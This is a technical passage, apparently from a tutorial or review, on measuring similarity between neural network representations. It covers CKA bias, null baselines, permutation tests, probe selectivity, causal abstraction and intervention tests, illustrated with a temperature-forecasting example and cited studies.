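Even under these assumptions, CKA and RSA can be low. Two networks can have the same matched units but different numbers of copies of each, or different scales, and the table of altered codes shows how much that changes CKA. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the similarity tables split into a core that the task determines and a remainder that it does not, and that the remainder can dominate the raw score. They propose removing the remainder before comparing.

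In the other direction, they show that nearly perfect CKA guarantees a correspondingly good Procrustes alignment. The guarantee covers total variance, so a variable that contributes little variance can still be missing. In the example with the missing wind, the best alignment leaves an error of about 1% of the total variance, which is all of the variance due to wind.

They also predict that among networks that do well on their task, regression scores should track behaviour better than CKA or RSA. Nobody has tested this. An earlier comparison found the opposite, but many of its networks had random weights and performed poorly, so the theory does not apply to them. In another study they cite, which scored many networks against brain data, regression scores correlated with CKA at 0.67, and CKA correlated with RSA at 0.64. A ranking of networks can therefore change with the measure even when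 the measures broadly agree.

### Distances that survive retraining

RSA and CKA compare distances or dot products between codes, so the codes have to be fixed at least up to rotation and a common scale. Many generative models, which turn codes into images or other data, do not meet that condition, because any smooth, invertible distortion of the codes can leave the data unchanged if the *decoder*, the part that produces the data, changes to compensate.

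Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, propose measuring distances in the model's output instead of between the codes themselves. The *geodesic distance* between two codes is the length of the shortest decoded path between them. Suppose a model with a single code, u, draws a thermometer whose column is 10u mm high. A second model uses v = u³ and draws a column whose height in mm is 10 times the cube root of v. Both models draw the same column, so they give the same geodesic distance between any two thermometer readings.

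| | Cold day | Mild day | Warm day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code u in the first model | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Code v in the second model | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| Height of the column (mm) | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The steps between the codes are both 1 in the first model but 7 and 19 in the second. Along the decoded path, both steps are 10 mm in both models. Syrota and colleagues prove that geodesic distances are the same in two models that produce the same distribution of data, provided that their decoders are smooth, can produce the same set of outputs, and never give two codes the same output. They also prove that straight-line distances between codes are identifiable only if the decoded surface has no curvature.

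To test this, they trained 30 copies of a model and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of images in every copy. For each pair they computed the coefficient of variation across the copies, which is suitable because distances have a natural zero. Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line distances for handwritten digits and for photographs of faces, although the decoder for faces was not guaranteed to give different outputs for different codes. The reported p-values are 1.00 because the null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less. The evidence for that hypothesis is the t statistics of −8.64 and −22.33, not the failure to reject it.

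Geodesic distances have two drawbacks. Computing each one requires a search for the shortest path, and the result depends on how we measure differences between outputs. For example, if a model predicts electricity demand, and demand changes more per degree in cold weather than in mild weather, then 0 and 5 °C will be further apart than 15 and 20 °C. These distances would be the same across retrained models, but they would measure changes in demand, so they would not match temperature differences even if every model had learned the temperature perfectly.

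### Choosing between CKA, regression and matching

CKA suits comparisons between two representations when no known variables are available and the variance of each direction matters. It is typically used to find corresponding layers in two networks, or to track how a layer's representation of a fixed set of inputs changes during training. It also suits theories that leave only a rotation and a common scale undetermined, though the Procrustes distance ignores the same transformations and is less dominated by the largest components.

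If the reference variable is known, regression or matching is a better choice than CKA. CKA can be low just because the representation also encodes other variables with larger variance. A high CKA doesn't establish that the variable is encoded separately from the others, because rotating a representation can mix separate codes without changing the score.

The two kinds of measure also work well together. Two electricity networks with a CKA of 0.99 almost certainly share their largest components, but one may still have lost the information about humidity. Regressing the humidity readings on each representation would show whether it has.

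## Chance levels, sample size and the choice of inputs

The electricity network's code ranks all five days correctly by temperature. There are 120 ways to order five days, so a code that is pure noise has a 1 in 60 chance of ranking them perfectly or in exact reverse. But a layer of a language model can have 4,096 codes, and a search through that many noise codes would find, on average, about 68 that do so. A score that involves a search therefore needs a *null baseline*, the score that the same procedure gives to a representation with no information about the reference variable.

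### The best of many noise codes

With more days such luck is rarer, and we can calculate how rare. If a code and a reference variable are unrelated, their correlation over n independent samples is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that it is further than t from zero is then at most about exp(−nt²/2). Among m codes, the expected number beyond t is at most m times that, which equals 1 when

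t = √(2 log(m)/n),

where log is the natural logarithm. The luckiest of m noise codes should have an absolute correlation of about this size. For 4,096 codes and 400 samples it is √(2 × 8.32/400) = 0.20, four times the standard deviation for a single code.

Averaging over variables in the MCC does not remove the effect of chance, because each variable is matched to the code that happens to correlate with it most strongly. If there are far more codes than variables, two variables rarely have the same best code, so the MCC of pure noise is also about 0.20.

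The baseline depends on the number of codes only through its logarithm. Lowering it to 0.1 takes about 1,660 samples with 4,096 codes and about 2,220 with sixteen times as many. Statisticians have proved a closely related law for the largest correlation among all pairs of p unrelated variables, which approaches 2√(log(p)/n) according to *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the asymptotic distributions of coherence* (2014). This is the formula above with m replaced by the number of pairs, about p²/2.

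Searching for combinations of codes raises the chance level much faster. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, describe data on gene activity in 90 people. A standard selection method picked 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene, and predictions from a regression on those 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the gene's actual activity. The best of 47,292 noise variables would explain roughly a fifth of the variance among 90 people. If each further noise variable explained a fifth of what was left, nine of them would reach a correlation of 0.93. Real genes vary together, which reduces the effective number of tries, so Fan and colleagues estimate the chance level by simulation, using the correlations in the data.

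### Does the number of codes per sample set the baseline?

Joshi and colleagues tested the standard scores on random codes that were independent of the reference variables. With half as many codes as samples, the MCC was about 0.83. R² stayed near 0 throughout because they computed it on held-out data, and the disentanglement score rose moderately when samples were scarce. They conclude in their preprint that the ratio of codes to samples (m/n) determines the MCC of random codes, and they warn against trusting the MCC when there is more than one code per ten samples.

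The formula, which the preprint also derives, does not support that rule. The preprint lists the formula's values at four ratios, all for m = 10, but the baseline at a given ratio depends strongly on the number of codes. With half as many codes as samples, the formula gives 0.48 for 10 codes and 20 samples but only 0.045 for 4,096 codes and 8,192 samples. The preprint's example of a risky case is a language model with 4,096 codes and a few hundred samples. With 400 samples, the ratio is about 10, a hundred times the supposed limit, and the formula gives 0.20. That baseline is too high to ignore, but an MCC of 0.9 would still be far above it.

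The measured scores are also higher than chance can easily explain. The last two columns below are estimates of the MCC, to the nearest 0.05, for ten noise codes matched with ten variables.

| Samples | Codes per sample | Formula | MCC reported for noise | Expected, all samples | Expected, a fifth of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
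| 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 |

Joshi and colleagues suggest that the formula falls short because it is loose for few codes and because small samples have heavy tails. But the formula is slightly too high for ten codes, and a correlation has lighter tails than a normal distribution because it can't exceed 1, so both effects would make the formula overestimate the scores. The reported scores are much closer to the last column, which would make sense if the program had computed the MCC on only the 20% of samples held out for testing, or four samples out of 20. This is a guess, since the preprint describes that split only for scores that need a trained probe.

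The paper appeared in the August 2026 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Its advice to report a random representation's score alongside the real one is sound and does not depend on the ratio rule. The rule's threshold of 0.1 is a poor substitute for that baseline. With 4,096 codes and 20,000 samples, a experiment would fail the threshold even though the formula gives a chance score of 0.03, while one with 10 codes and 101 samples would pass with a chance score of 0.21.

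### The bias of CKA

For CKA, the ratio of codes to samples really does matter. Suppose two unrelated representations each have d independent codes of variance 1. Every covariance between a code in one and a code in the other should be 0, but over n samples its square averages about 1/n. There are d² such pairs, so the numerator of CKA is about d²/n. Pairing a representation with itself gives d variances of about 1, plus the same d²/n from chance covariances. Therefore

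CKA ≈ (d²/n)/(d + d²/n) = d/(n + d).

With 4,096 codes in each representation and 400 samples, two sets of pure noise have a CKA of 0.91. CKA adds up the squares of all the chance correlations, whereas MCC uses only the largest, which grows slowly as the number of correlations increases.

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 samples and 1,024 codes with other random matrices of up to 250,000 codes. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of codes. The general version of the formula they quote implies values of 0.07 with ten codes and 0.71 with 250,000. CKA approaches 1 only if both representations have many more codes than samples.

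They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same photographs. Shuffling the recordings, so that each photograph was paired with the response to a different one, should have destroyed any similarity. But ordinary CKA fell only slightly for brain scans of responses to 720 images, and it did not fall at all for magnetic recordings.

The bias comes from the diagonal of each table of dot products. A diagonal entry compares an input with itself, so it is large in any representation, and the large entries in the two tables coincide. *Debiased CKA* sets the diagonal to zero and replaces every other entry K_ij by

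K_ij − (R_i + R_j)/(n − 2) + S/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

where R_i is the sum of row i and S the sum of the whole table. It then takes the cosine as before, and the result can be slightly negative. In the experiment of Murphy and colleagues, it was about zero for random and shuffled data. For the real brain scans it was small but positive, and it recovered a known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early layers of the network. It found no similarity with the magnetic recordings. Without the correction, damage to a representation can even look like an improvement. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to a language model's representations raised ordinary CKA but not the debiased version.

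A second bias appears when researchers see only some of the codes, as when they record a few hundred neurons from a brain. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) traces it to the denominator of CKA, which pairs every recorded neuron with itself and is therefore too large, making the score too low. Further corrections reduce the bias, but *Centered Kernel Distance* proves that no estimator of CKA can remove it entirely. The squared distance between the two tables, without CKA's normalisation, has an unbiased estimator. Researchers who can read every code in an artificial network face only the first bias.

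### Shuffling the reference variable

A *permutation test* provides a null baseline for any score without a formula. We shuffle the reference variable so that each day gets some other day's temperature, repeat the whole procedure and record the score. We do this K times to get a distribution of chance scores. To calculate the p-value, we count the shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by K + 1. With 200 shuffles and none as high, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Shuffling leaves the codes unchanged, so the test accounts for correlations among them, which a baseline of independent noise codes does not.

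The shuffled runs have to include every choice the researcher made. If the reported score is the best over 30 layers, the score for each shuffle should also be the best over 30 layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applies this to comparisons between models, using the same shuffle for every layer of a model. It then rescales the score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and sets anything below τ to 0. For example, a CKA of 0.92 with a τ of 0.90 becomes 0.2.

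A prominent earlier finding was that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. On 204 pairs of these models and 1,024 pairs of images and texts, calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Larger models have wider layers and more of them, and both raise the highest CKA expected by chance. For a score that counts shared nearest neighbours, the correlation was still about 0.85 after calibration. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same calibration.

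Shuffling assumes that under the null hypothesis any day could have had any other day's temperature. But temperatures on nearby days are similar, so a slowly drifting code can follow them for weeks by chance. If two unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.9 between one day and the next, their correlation over a year varies as much as it would over 38 independent days. The largest correlation among 4,096 such codes would be nearly 0.6, but an ordinary shuffle would give 0.2 because it breaks up the drift. Shifting the whole temperature series by a random number of days keeps most of the drift intact. For video frames or repeated measurements of the same person, the shuffle should move each video's frames or each person's measurements together.

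A low p-value is evidence that a correlation is not due to chance, but it does not indicate a close match. With 10,000 independent samples, a correlation of 0.05 between the code and the temperature is five standard deviations from zero, yet the code explains only 0.25% of the temperature's variance.

### Held-out data, intervals and noise ceilings

Regression needs separate test data as soon as the number of codes is more than a small fraction of the number of samples. With n samples, regression on m noise codes gives an average R² of m/(n − 1) on the data used for fitting. For 400 samples, this is 0.25 with 100 codes, and with 4,096 codes the regression can fit any variable perfectly, even coin tosses. On new data, the 100 noise codes would have an R² of about −0.34, because the fitted weights add noise to the prediction. Penalising large weights brings this close to 0. The strength of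 the penalty is also fitted, so it should be chosen without the test data.

The same remedy works when we search for the best pairing. If we choose the pairing for the MCC on 200 samples and compute the correlations on another 200, the baseline for 4,096 noise codes drops from 0.20 to about 0.06. The remaining 0.06 comes from taking absolute values, and it disappears if we also keep the signs of the correlations from the first 200 samples.

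Even an unbiased score varies from sample to sample, so a confidence interval is also needed. For a correlation, the usual method applies Fisher's transformation, ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and transforms back. For the electricity network's r of 0.992, the interval runs from 0.88 to 0.9995 with five days, and from 0.986 to 0.995 with fifty. This method assumes independent samples and roughly normal variables. The bootstrap, which is more general, repeatedly draws days at random with replacement, recomputes the score each time and takes the range of the middle 95% of scores. Like the shuffle, it should draw whole videos or weeks if the samples within them are related. *Centered Kernel Distance* recommends resampling neurons as well as inputs when both are samples from something larger. A confidence interval does not correct bias. If the luckiest of 4,096 codes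 was found by searching the same data, its bootstrap interval describes the inflated score.

Measurement errors in the reference variable, like the thermometer's errors, limit the best possible score to a value called the *noise ceiling*. With a ceiling of 0.926, a network that scores 0.911 has reached 98% of the possible score. Judging how much a network has missed requires the ceiling, but ranking codes against the same readings does not, because the measurement errors lower all their scores by the same factor.

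### How the inputs change the score

None of these methods corrects for the choice of inputs. The correlation between a code and a variable depends on the set of inputs, and it can change completely on another set, even with unlimited data. For example, if a code equals t², its correlation with t is about 0.97 when t is spread evenly over [0, 1] and zero when t is spread evenly over [−1, 1].

| Interval | Correlation between t and t² |
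|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.996 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.968 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 |

To see why, write t = c + x, where c is the middle of the interval and x runs from −h to h. Then t² = c² + 2cx + x². The term 2cx is a straight line and x² is the curvature. Working out the variances gives, for positive c,

r = 1/√(1 + h²/(15c²)).

On a short interval far from zero the straight part dominates, and on an interval centred at zero only the curvature is left.

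Electricity demand rises in both cold and hot weather, because people use heaters and air conditioning. Suppose a network's code follows a similar pattern and equals the squared difference between the temperature and a comfortable 18 °C. In a winter with temperatures spread evenly from −2 to 8 °C, the code's correlation with temperature is −0.996. In a summer from 28 to 38 °C it is +0.996, and over a range from 3 to 33 °C it is 0. Someone with only winter data would conclude that the network has learned temperature with a reversed sign. Almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a narrow enough range, so a high correlation there is not enough to tell whether the network has learned the variable itself or a nonlinear function of it.

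Noise has the opposite effect. The electricity network's error of about 0.9 °C barely lowers the correlation outdoors, but in the greenhouse, where temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, it would reduce the correlation to 0.5/√(0.5² + 0.9²), or about 0.49. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. Conversely, testing only on the hottest and coldest days raises the correlation without making the code more accurate. Correlations from different ranges are therefore hard to compare, so it is useful to report the error in degrees as well.

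Outliers can create a correlation as well as destroy one. If a code and temperature, both standardised, are uncorrelated over 99 days, adding one day on which both are at 10 raises the correlation to exactly 0.5. A rank correlation would be only about 0.03. A scatter plot shows the problem, as it does for the U-shaped code.

Shared causes are harder to spot, because the scatter plot can look ordinary. If a code and the temperature each have a correlation of 0.9 with the season and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. More data from the same city won't lower it. One check is to compute the correlation within each month, where the season barely changes. Another is to look for inputs where the temperature is unusual for the season, such as a warm week in January. Moving the network from Oslo to Melbourne would be a harsher test, since a code that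 is high every July would then have a negative correlation with temperature.

A good match on one distribution of inputs can thus fail on another because the relationship may curve over the new range, the shared cause may stop operating, or the inputs may reach a region that the first set never covered. The Mirage reward got a near-perfect score on the expert's data because that data left such a region uncovered. A random sample of everyday data gives a fair estimate of how well the match holds on such data, but it may contain too few unusual cases to tell rival explanations apart. Reporting a second score, on inputs chosen to separate those explanations, is therefore useful alongside the everyday score.

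### Reporting a comparison

1. State which transformations of the codes count as harmless, and choose a score that ignores those and no others.
2. Fix the inputs before looking at any scores. Give their source and the range of the reference variable, and include cases in which it differs from its likely stand-ins.
3. Choose the layer, code, pairing, scale and shift on one part of the data, and compute the score on another. Keep related samples together.
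4. Repeat the whole procedure with the reference variable shuffled, and print that score next to the real one.
5. Give a confidence interval, and a scatter plot of the fitted values against the true ones. Add the noise ceiling if the reference variable was measured with error.

The five days of the electricity network fail at the third step, because no split leaves enough days on both sides.

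## Whether the network uses the variable it matches

Suppose the electricity network's code passes every check in the previous section. Its correlation with temperature is high on held-out days, far above the null baseline, and stays high in a warm week in January. It is tempting to conclude that the network forecasts demand by estimating the temperature. That explanation rests on four premises:

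1. Someone can read the temperature from the representation.
2. The representation itself contains the temperature, so the fitted map doesn't have to work it out.
3. Later layers use it.
4. Changing it changes the forecast as the explanation predicts.

A high correlation establishes the first premise for inputs like those tested. It also supports the second if the fitted map is simple enough, and a scale and shift is about as simple as a map can be. It can't support the other two, because its calculation doesn't use the later layers or the forecast, so it would be just as high if the next layer multiplied the code by zero.

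### How much the fitted map can do

A scale and shift can only stretch a code and move it up or down. If the fitted values contain a cold snap on 3 March, the code contained it too, because two fitted numbers can't create one. A flexible map can create patterns that the code lacks. For example, the electricity network takes the date, wind and cloud cover as inputs, and its first layer may do little more than copy them. A large neural network trained as a probe on that layer could learn that July is warm and that clear winter nights are cold, and then predict the temperature quite well. The probe, not the electricity network, would have worked out the temperature. Testing the probe on new days would not reveal this, since the relationship it learned is real.

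Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the first layer of the language model ELMo. For comparison, they trained the same probes on a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. English grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag. Memorising works on held-out data too, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences.

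| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on parts of speech and by 21.6 points on random tags, so its small advantage on parts of speech may come from memorising. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on random tags. Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer had the higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0.

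For numerical variables, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the values ten times and reports the fraction by which the probe's error is lower than the error with shuffled values. An error of 0.9 °C against a shuffled error of 7 °C would give 0.87. A stricter control shuffles only within groups. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed, which depends partly on the state's position in the chain. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat this control.

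A high score on a control task can depend on the representation as well as the probe, because random tags are easy to learn from a representation that makes each word easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe reached 74% on random tags. By that measure, it would be the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

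Flexible maps cause the same trouble when researchers test a whole algorithm instead of one variable. In the framework of *causal abstraction*, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network. An *alignment map* specifies that part. It is an invertible function that turns a layer's codes into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. To test the map, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy those coordinates from one run into the other, convert back to codes and check whether the output matches the algorithm's output when its variable is changed in the same way.

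In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without limits on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different codes, and that each layer's codes can be set to produce any possible output. The first lets the map look up any function of the input from the codes, and the second lets it send the altered codes to a point that gives the required answer, so the map itself carries out the algorithm.

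The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on small Pythia language models. In the test sentences, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. A flexible nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. A linear map came close to 100% only for a fully trained model.

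Linear maps fail on random networks, so their success on a trained one is informative. But they miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly, and researchers disagree about how often networks do this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable that way. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

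### Forces between particles

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, went well beyond showing that a learned variable matches a known one. They simulated four or eight interacting particles and trained a *graph network* to predict each particle's acceleration. The network has two learned parts. The first takes a pair of particles and computes a list of numbers, the message from one to the other. The second computes a particle's acceleration from its own properties and the sum of the messages it receives. Newton's laws have the same structure, since the forces on a particle add up and dividing the total by its mass gives its acceleration. The training data contained accelerations but no forces.

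Summing the messages is the reason to expect them to match the forces linearly. Multiplying every force by the same invertible matrix multiplies the total by that matrix, and the second part can undo it. If the messages were cubed forces, their sum would not determine the total force. Forces of 1 and 12 add up to 13, and forces of 9 and 10 add up to 19, but the cubes add up to 1,729 in both cases, so the second part could not predict the right acceleration for both. The exception is the receiving particle's mass, which the second part also takes as input. The messages could just as well be forces divided by that mass, and a linear fit to the forces would then score lower.

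Cranmer and colleagues took the two or three message components with the largest variance, one for each dimension of space, and regressed each on the components of the true force. The table gives R² for some of the simulations.

| Simulation | 100 components | 100 components with a penalty on their size | 2 or 3 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Force proportional to 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
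| Force proportional to 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.977 | 0.994 |
| Electric charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.980 |

The fit used only a few of the 100 components, so the near-zero values in the first column do not mean that the forces were missing. Cranmer and colleagues write that all the networks with compact messages learned something highly correlated with the forces, but the penalised network failed on charges. A different penalty gave values between 0.19 and 0.88.

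The network's design settles the third premise, because the predicted acceleration can depend on other particles only through the messages. Cranmer and colleagues also applied symbolic regression, an automated search for short formulas that fit data, and recovered known force laws from the messages without any hint about the form of the law. In the full method, formulas replace all the learned parts of the network and are used to make the predictions. These formulas generalised to unfamiliar data better than the network they came from, which is much stronger evidence than an R² of 1.

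*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the work, also tested networks on systems with more particles than in training and found improved generalisation. This is a demanding test of the shift because, if every message contained an arbitrary constant, a particle would receive it once from each other particle, so a correction learned for four particles would be wrong for eight.

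### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, chose a reference variable they could compute exactly. They trained transformers to predict the next token in sequences they generated from processes with a few hidden states. An ideal predictor keeps a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every token. For one process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle.

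An affine map from the transformer's 64 codes to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal. This map has 195 fitted numbers instead of two, so it could have overfitted. When Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief state belonged to which sequence, the best map sent every sequence to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted on 20% of the data had a similar error on the other 80%, and the error fell as the transformer trained.

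The representations just before the output have to reflect the next-token probabilities, which for this process are closely related to the belief states. In a second process, different belief states can have the same next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit doesn't affect the probabilities for the second, but it does matter for the third, so a transformer that tracks beliefs should still distinguish a first bit of 0 from a first bit of 1. In a trained transformer, the distances between representations matched the distances between true belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token probabilities. Finding this structure required combining the representations from all layers, because the final layer alone did not contain it.

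These controls support the first two premises, but they do not show that the transformer uses the belief state later. A transformer can attend to all earlier tokens, so it could compute the third bit directly from the first two, without a stored belief state.

### Readable but unused variables

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a variable that a probe can read from a network even though the network doesn't use it. The example is a language model with an added neuron that is 1 when the subject of the sentence is feminine and −1 when it is masculine. The neuron has no connections to later layers. A probe can read the gender from it without error, but adding it doesn't change the model's output on any input.

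The usual way to detect such a case is *ablation*, removing the variable and measuring how much performance drops. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the most common version removes too little because it deletes only the direction a linear probe found. Suppose a layer stores a variable y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation deletes that copy, but a new probe can read the second just as well. If later layers use the second copy, performance doesn't change, and someone might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need y. If they use the first, performance drops even though the layer still contains y.

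Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as parity, in which a network reads a string of bits and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then kept fitting probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions had been deleted. On parity and a task about combining permutations, deleting one direction reduced the networks' advantage over guessing by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network type. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

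In one run, the variable seemed to be readable but unnecessary. Deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, but the network still solved the parity task. However, parity may have survived in a nonlinear form, which this method does not remove.

The largest components of a representation can also be poor predictors of a network's output. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024) trained two networks to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise on command. In the network with small output weights, the two largest principal components predicted the output with an R² of 0.99. In the network with large output weights, the R² was only 0.005, and the two components rotated in the same direction regardless of the output's direction. Predicting that network's output with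 an R² above 0.9 required eight components.

A network can perform badly even when its representations almost completely match those of a working network. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, damaged language models and then restored their internal representations until CKA with the originals was about 0.99. The models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times as high as the originals'. Training on the original models' outputs instead brought perplexity to within about 1% of the originals', although the representations were no better aligned than before. Han argues that a model's abilities depend on the representation together with the weights applied to it. CKA may also have missed damage to low-variance components.

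### Similar outputs from different representations

Roeder and colleagues proved that two models with identical output probabilities have linearly related representations if their outputs are diverse enough. Separately trained models almost never have identical output probabilities, though. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (NeurIPS 2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues studied models whose probabilities are merely close. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities, and proved that it can be arbitrarily small while the representations remain far from linearly related.

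Suppose two models see the same photograph of a cat.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.998 | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |
| Model B | 0.998 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |

The KL divergence is only 0.0018 × log 19, or about 0.005, because it gives little weight to unlikely answers. But the representation depends on the logarithms of probability ratios. Model A gives a dog 19 times the probability of a truck, and model B does the reverse, so A places the photograph nearer to dogs and B places it nearer to trucks. Dividing the small probabilities by 100 would also divide the divergence by 100, but it wouldn't change this disagreement.

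In a simulation based on the proof, Nielsen and colleagues reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001. They also found two trained image classifiers with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 whose average canonical correlation was only 0.55. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one classifier's representation, and between cars and horses in the other's. This pair is weaker evidence than the simulation because the classifiers' outputs were not close to equal, with a divergence of about 1.1.

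A stricter measure of closeness restores the similarity. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compare the models' *logits*, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. They centre the logits for each input at zero and take the root-mean-square distance d between the two models' logits. In the cat example, d is √2 × log 19, or about 4.2, however small the unlikely probabilities are. If the representations have m dimensions, then

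average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ),

where μ is the smallest variance of one model's logits among the m directions they occupy. A small KL divergence implies a small d only if no probability falls below some level τ, and even then the guarantee is weak:

d² ≤ 4(log τ)²/τ × KL divergence.

With τ = 0.001, a divergence of 0.0001 still allows d² to be as large as 19.

Whether a network uses a known variable affects whether that variable remains readable. Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher network to recognise 33 classes of birds and to make 33 attributes, such as crest colour, readable by a linear probe. Student networks then learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

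| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on attributes | Average canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Student trained on squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would score 0.03. The first student classified birds slightly better than its teacher but had lost almost all the linearly readable information about attributes, despite a canonical correlation of 0.79. Someone who finds a variable in one network therefore has to look for it again in another network, even if both give the same answers.

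Networks with the same outputs can also use different algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms into transformers by hand. All six check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, but four sort the list and two count. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Their score is near 1 when two groups of networks can't be distinguished by the linear similarity of their representations. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The representations contained evidence about the algorithm that was missing from the outputs.

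### Changing the code by a known number of degrees

The most direct test of the third and fourth premises is to change the code and see what happens to the forecast. We can use the fitted line to specify that change in degrees.

1. Fit a line that predicts the code from the temperature. In the electricity network its slope is 0.1 units per degree.
2. Write down what the explanation predicts. Suppose demand rises by 40 megawatts per degree in summer, and the explanation is that the network forecasts this rise through the code. On a day of 25 °C, another 5 degrees should then add 200 megawatts.
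3. Run the network on that day, add 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the code, leave the layer's other codes alone, and let the later layers finish the calculation.
4. Compare the change in the forecast with 200 megawatts, and repeat the test for other days and other changes.

In the first step, we predict the code from the temperature because we need to know how far the code moves when the temperature rises. Predicting the temperature from the code and inverting the slope would overestimate that change, by a factor of four if the correlation were 0.5.

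The arbitrary unit cancels out in this test. If the next layer multiplies the code u by w, the test adds w × 0.1 × 5 to that layer's result. Replacing u with au + b changes the slope to 0.1a and the weight to w/a, so the product stays the same, and b drops out because the test uses only differences. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives the general version, in which interventions carry over exactly through any invertible change of coordinates. It also points out that agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented.

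| Change in the forecast | Possible reason |
|---|---|
| About 200 megawatts | Later layers use the code as the explanation predicts |
| About 80 megawatts | Other codes carry part of the temperature |
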